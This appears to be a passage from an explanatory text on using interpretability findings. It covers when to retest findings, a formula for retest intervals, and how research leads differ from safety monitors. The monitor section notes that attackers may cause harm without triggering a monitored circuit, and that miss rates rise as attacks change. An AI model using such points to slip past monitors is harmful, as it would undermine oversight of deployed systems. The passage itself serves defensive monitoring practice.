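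The agreement may also be less complete than it sounds. In the 2023 experiments by Zhong and colleagues, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met a strict test for circular representations, and the team left the others for later study. The defenders' best support comes from narrow claims put to demanding tests, such as Bugaud's predictions about 300 new networks. Such claims are more likely to last, but they cover less of what people want to know about large models.

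### What to do between revisions

The simplest precaution is to use a finding only on the kinds of input that researchers have tested it on. A user who has to apply it to other kinds can first check whether it holds on a small sample of them.

Users can also decide in advance which events will make them retest a finding, including the discovery of a problem with the test method. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined faithfulness tests that ablate everything outside a circuit and so change the conditions in which it works. They edited known circuits, including the one for indirect object identification (IOI), to make alternatives of equal size, and found that faithfulness scores sometimes favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Anyone who had used these scores to choose between two circuits would have reason to compare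 them again.

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The original probing data on the new weights |
| Users bring a new language, format or length of text | A fresh sample of that kind of input |
| The feature or probe fires much more or less often | A labelled sample of recent inputs |
| The number format or batch size changes | The old inputs, compared one by one |
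| Someone finds a flaw in the metric or ablation | The old inputs with a corrected method |
| Someone proposes a rival explanation | Inputs on which the two explanations disagree |
| A finding that this one depends on changes | The part that relied on it |
| People start using the finding for something riskier | The inputs and error rates that matter for the new use |

How much to test a finding depends on how much damage relying on it would do if it were wrong. When the damage is lost time, a single retest is worthwhile if the chance that the finding fails, multiplied by the hours that would be lost, is greater than the hours the retest takes. If a retest takes 4 hours and relying on a false finding would waste 10, the retest is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 40 per cent. If the mistake would waste 1,000 hours, any chance above 0.4 per cent is enough.

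Some changes give no warning, so a finding in continuous use also needs regular retests. Suppose a retest costs C, harmful shifts happen at an average rate of λ per day, and each day of an undetected shift costs h. With a retest every T days, a shift goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. The total cost per day is then about

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}$$

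If a retest costs £1,000, a shift happens about once in 200 days and an undetected shift costs £100 a day, the best interval between retests is about 63 days. If an undetected shift costs £10,000 a day instead, the interval falls to about 6 days. This calculation assumes that shifts are rare compared with retests and that a retest always detects them. Its inputs will usually be guesses, but a hundredfold error in the daily cost changes the interval only tenfold.

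### Research leads and safety monitors

A research lead is a finding that helps someone decide what to study next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating findings as leads when researchers interpret a model to learn about something in the world, such as biology. The mechanism they find in the model should suggest hypotheses, which they then test independently. A lead can be useful even if it is probably wrong, as long as it is more promising than the alternatives and takes little work to check.

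A safety monitor has to work on requests as they arrive, and people may be harmed when it fails. If a service receives ten attacks a day and its monitor misses 5 per cent of them, one attack gets through every two days. If the attacks change and the miss rate rises to 40 per cent, four get through each day, possibly without anyone noticing.

| | Research lead | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | The idea is worth the time it takes to check | The rates of misses and false alarms hold for current requests |
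| Who chooses the inputs | The researcher | Users, some of whom are trying to avoid detection |
| Evidence to ask for | A clear claim and one good measurement | Recent tests on every important kind of request, including deliberate attacks |
| What to do after a trigger | Note the doubt and test it when convenient | Use a backup, such as a second classifier, until the retest is complete |

A high grade for an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good monitor. *Case Studies* grades probes as Proposed, but a probe can still be a good monitor if its error rates are low on current requests. A monitor based on a well-understood circuit can fail if attackers find a way to cause harm without activating that circuit.

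The demand for current error rates may partly explain why organisations have been slow to use interpretability where mistakes are dangerous. Lan and colleagues report that many findings go unused in areas such as medical AI because the people responsible cannot certify them as valid. A general certificate for a monitor would not solve this, because it would go out of date as the requests changed. A hospital would do better to ask the supplier for the monitor's miss rate on the hospital's own recent cases, the date of the last test and the events that would prompt a new one.
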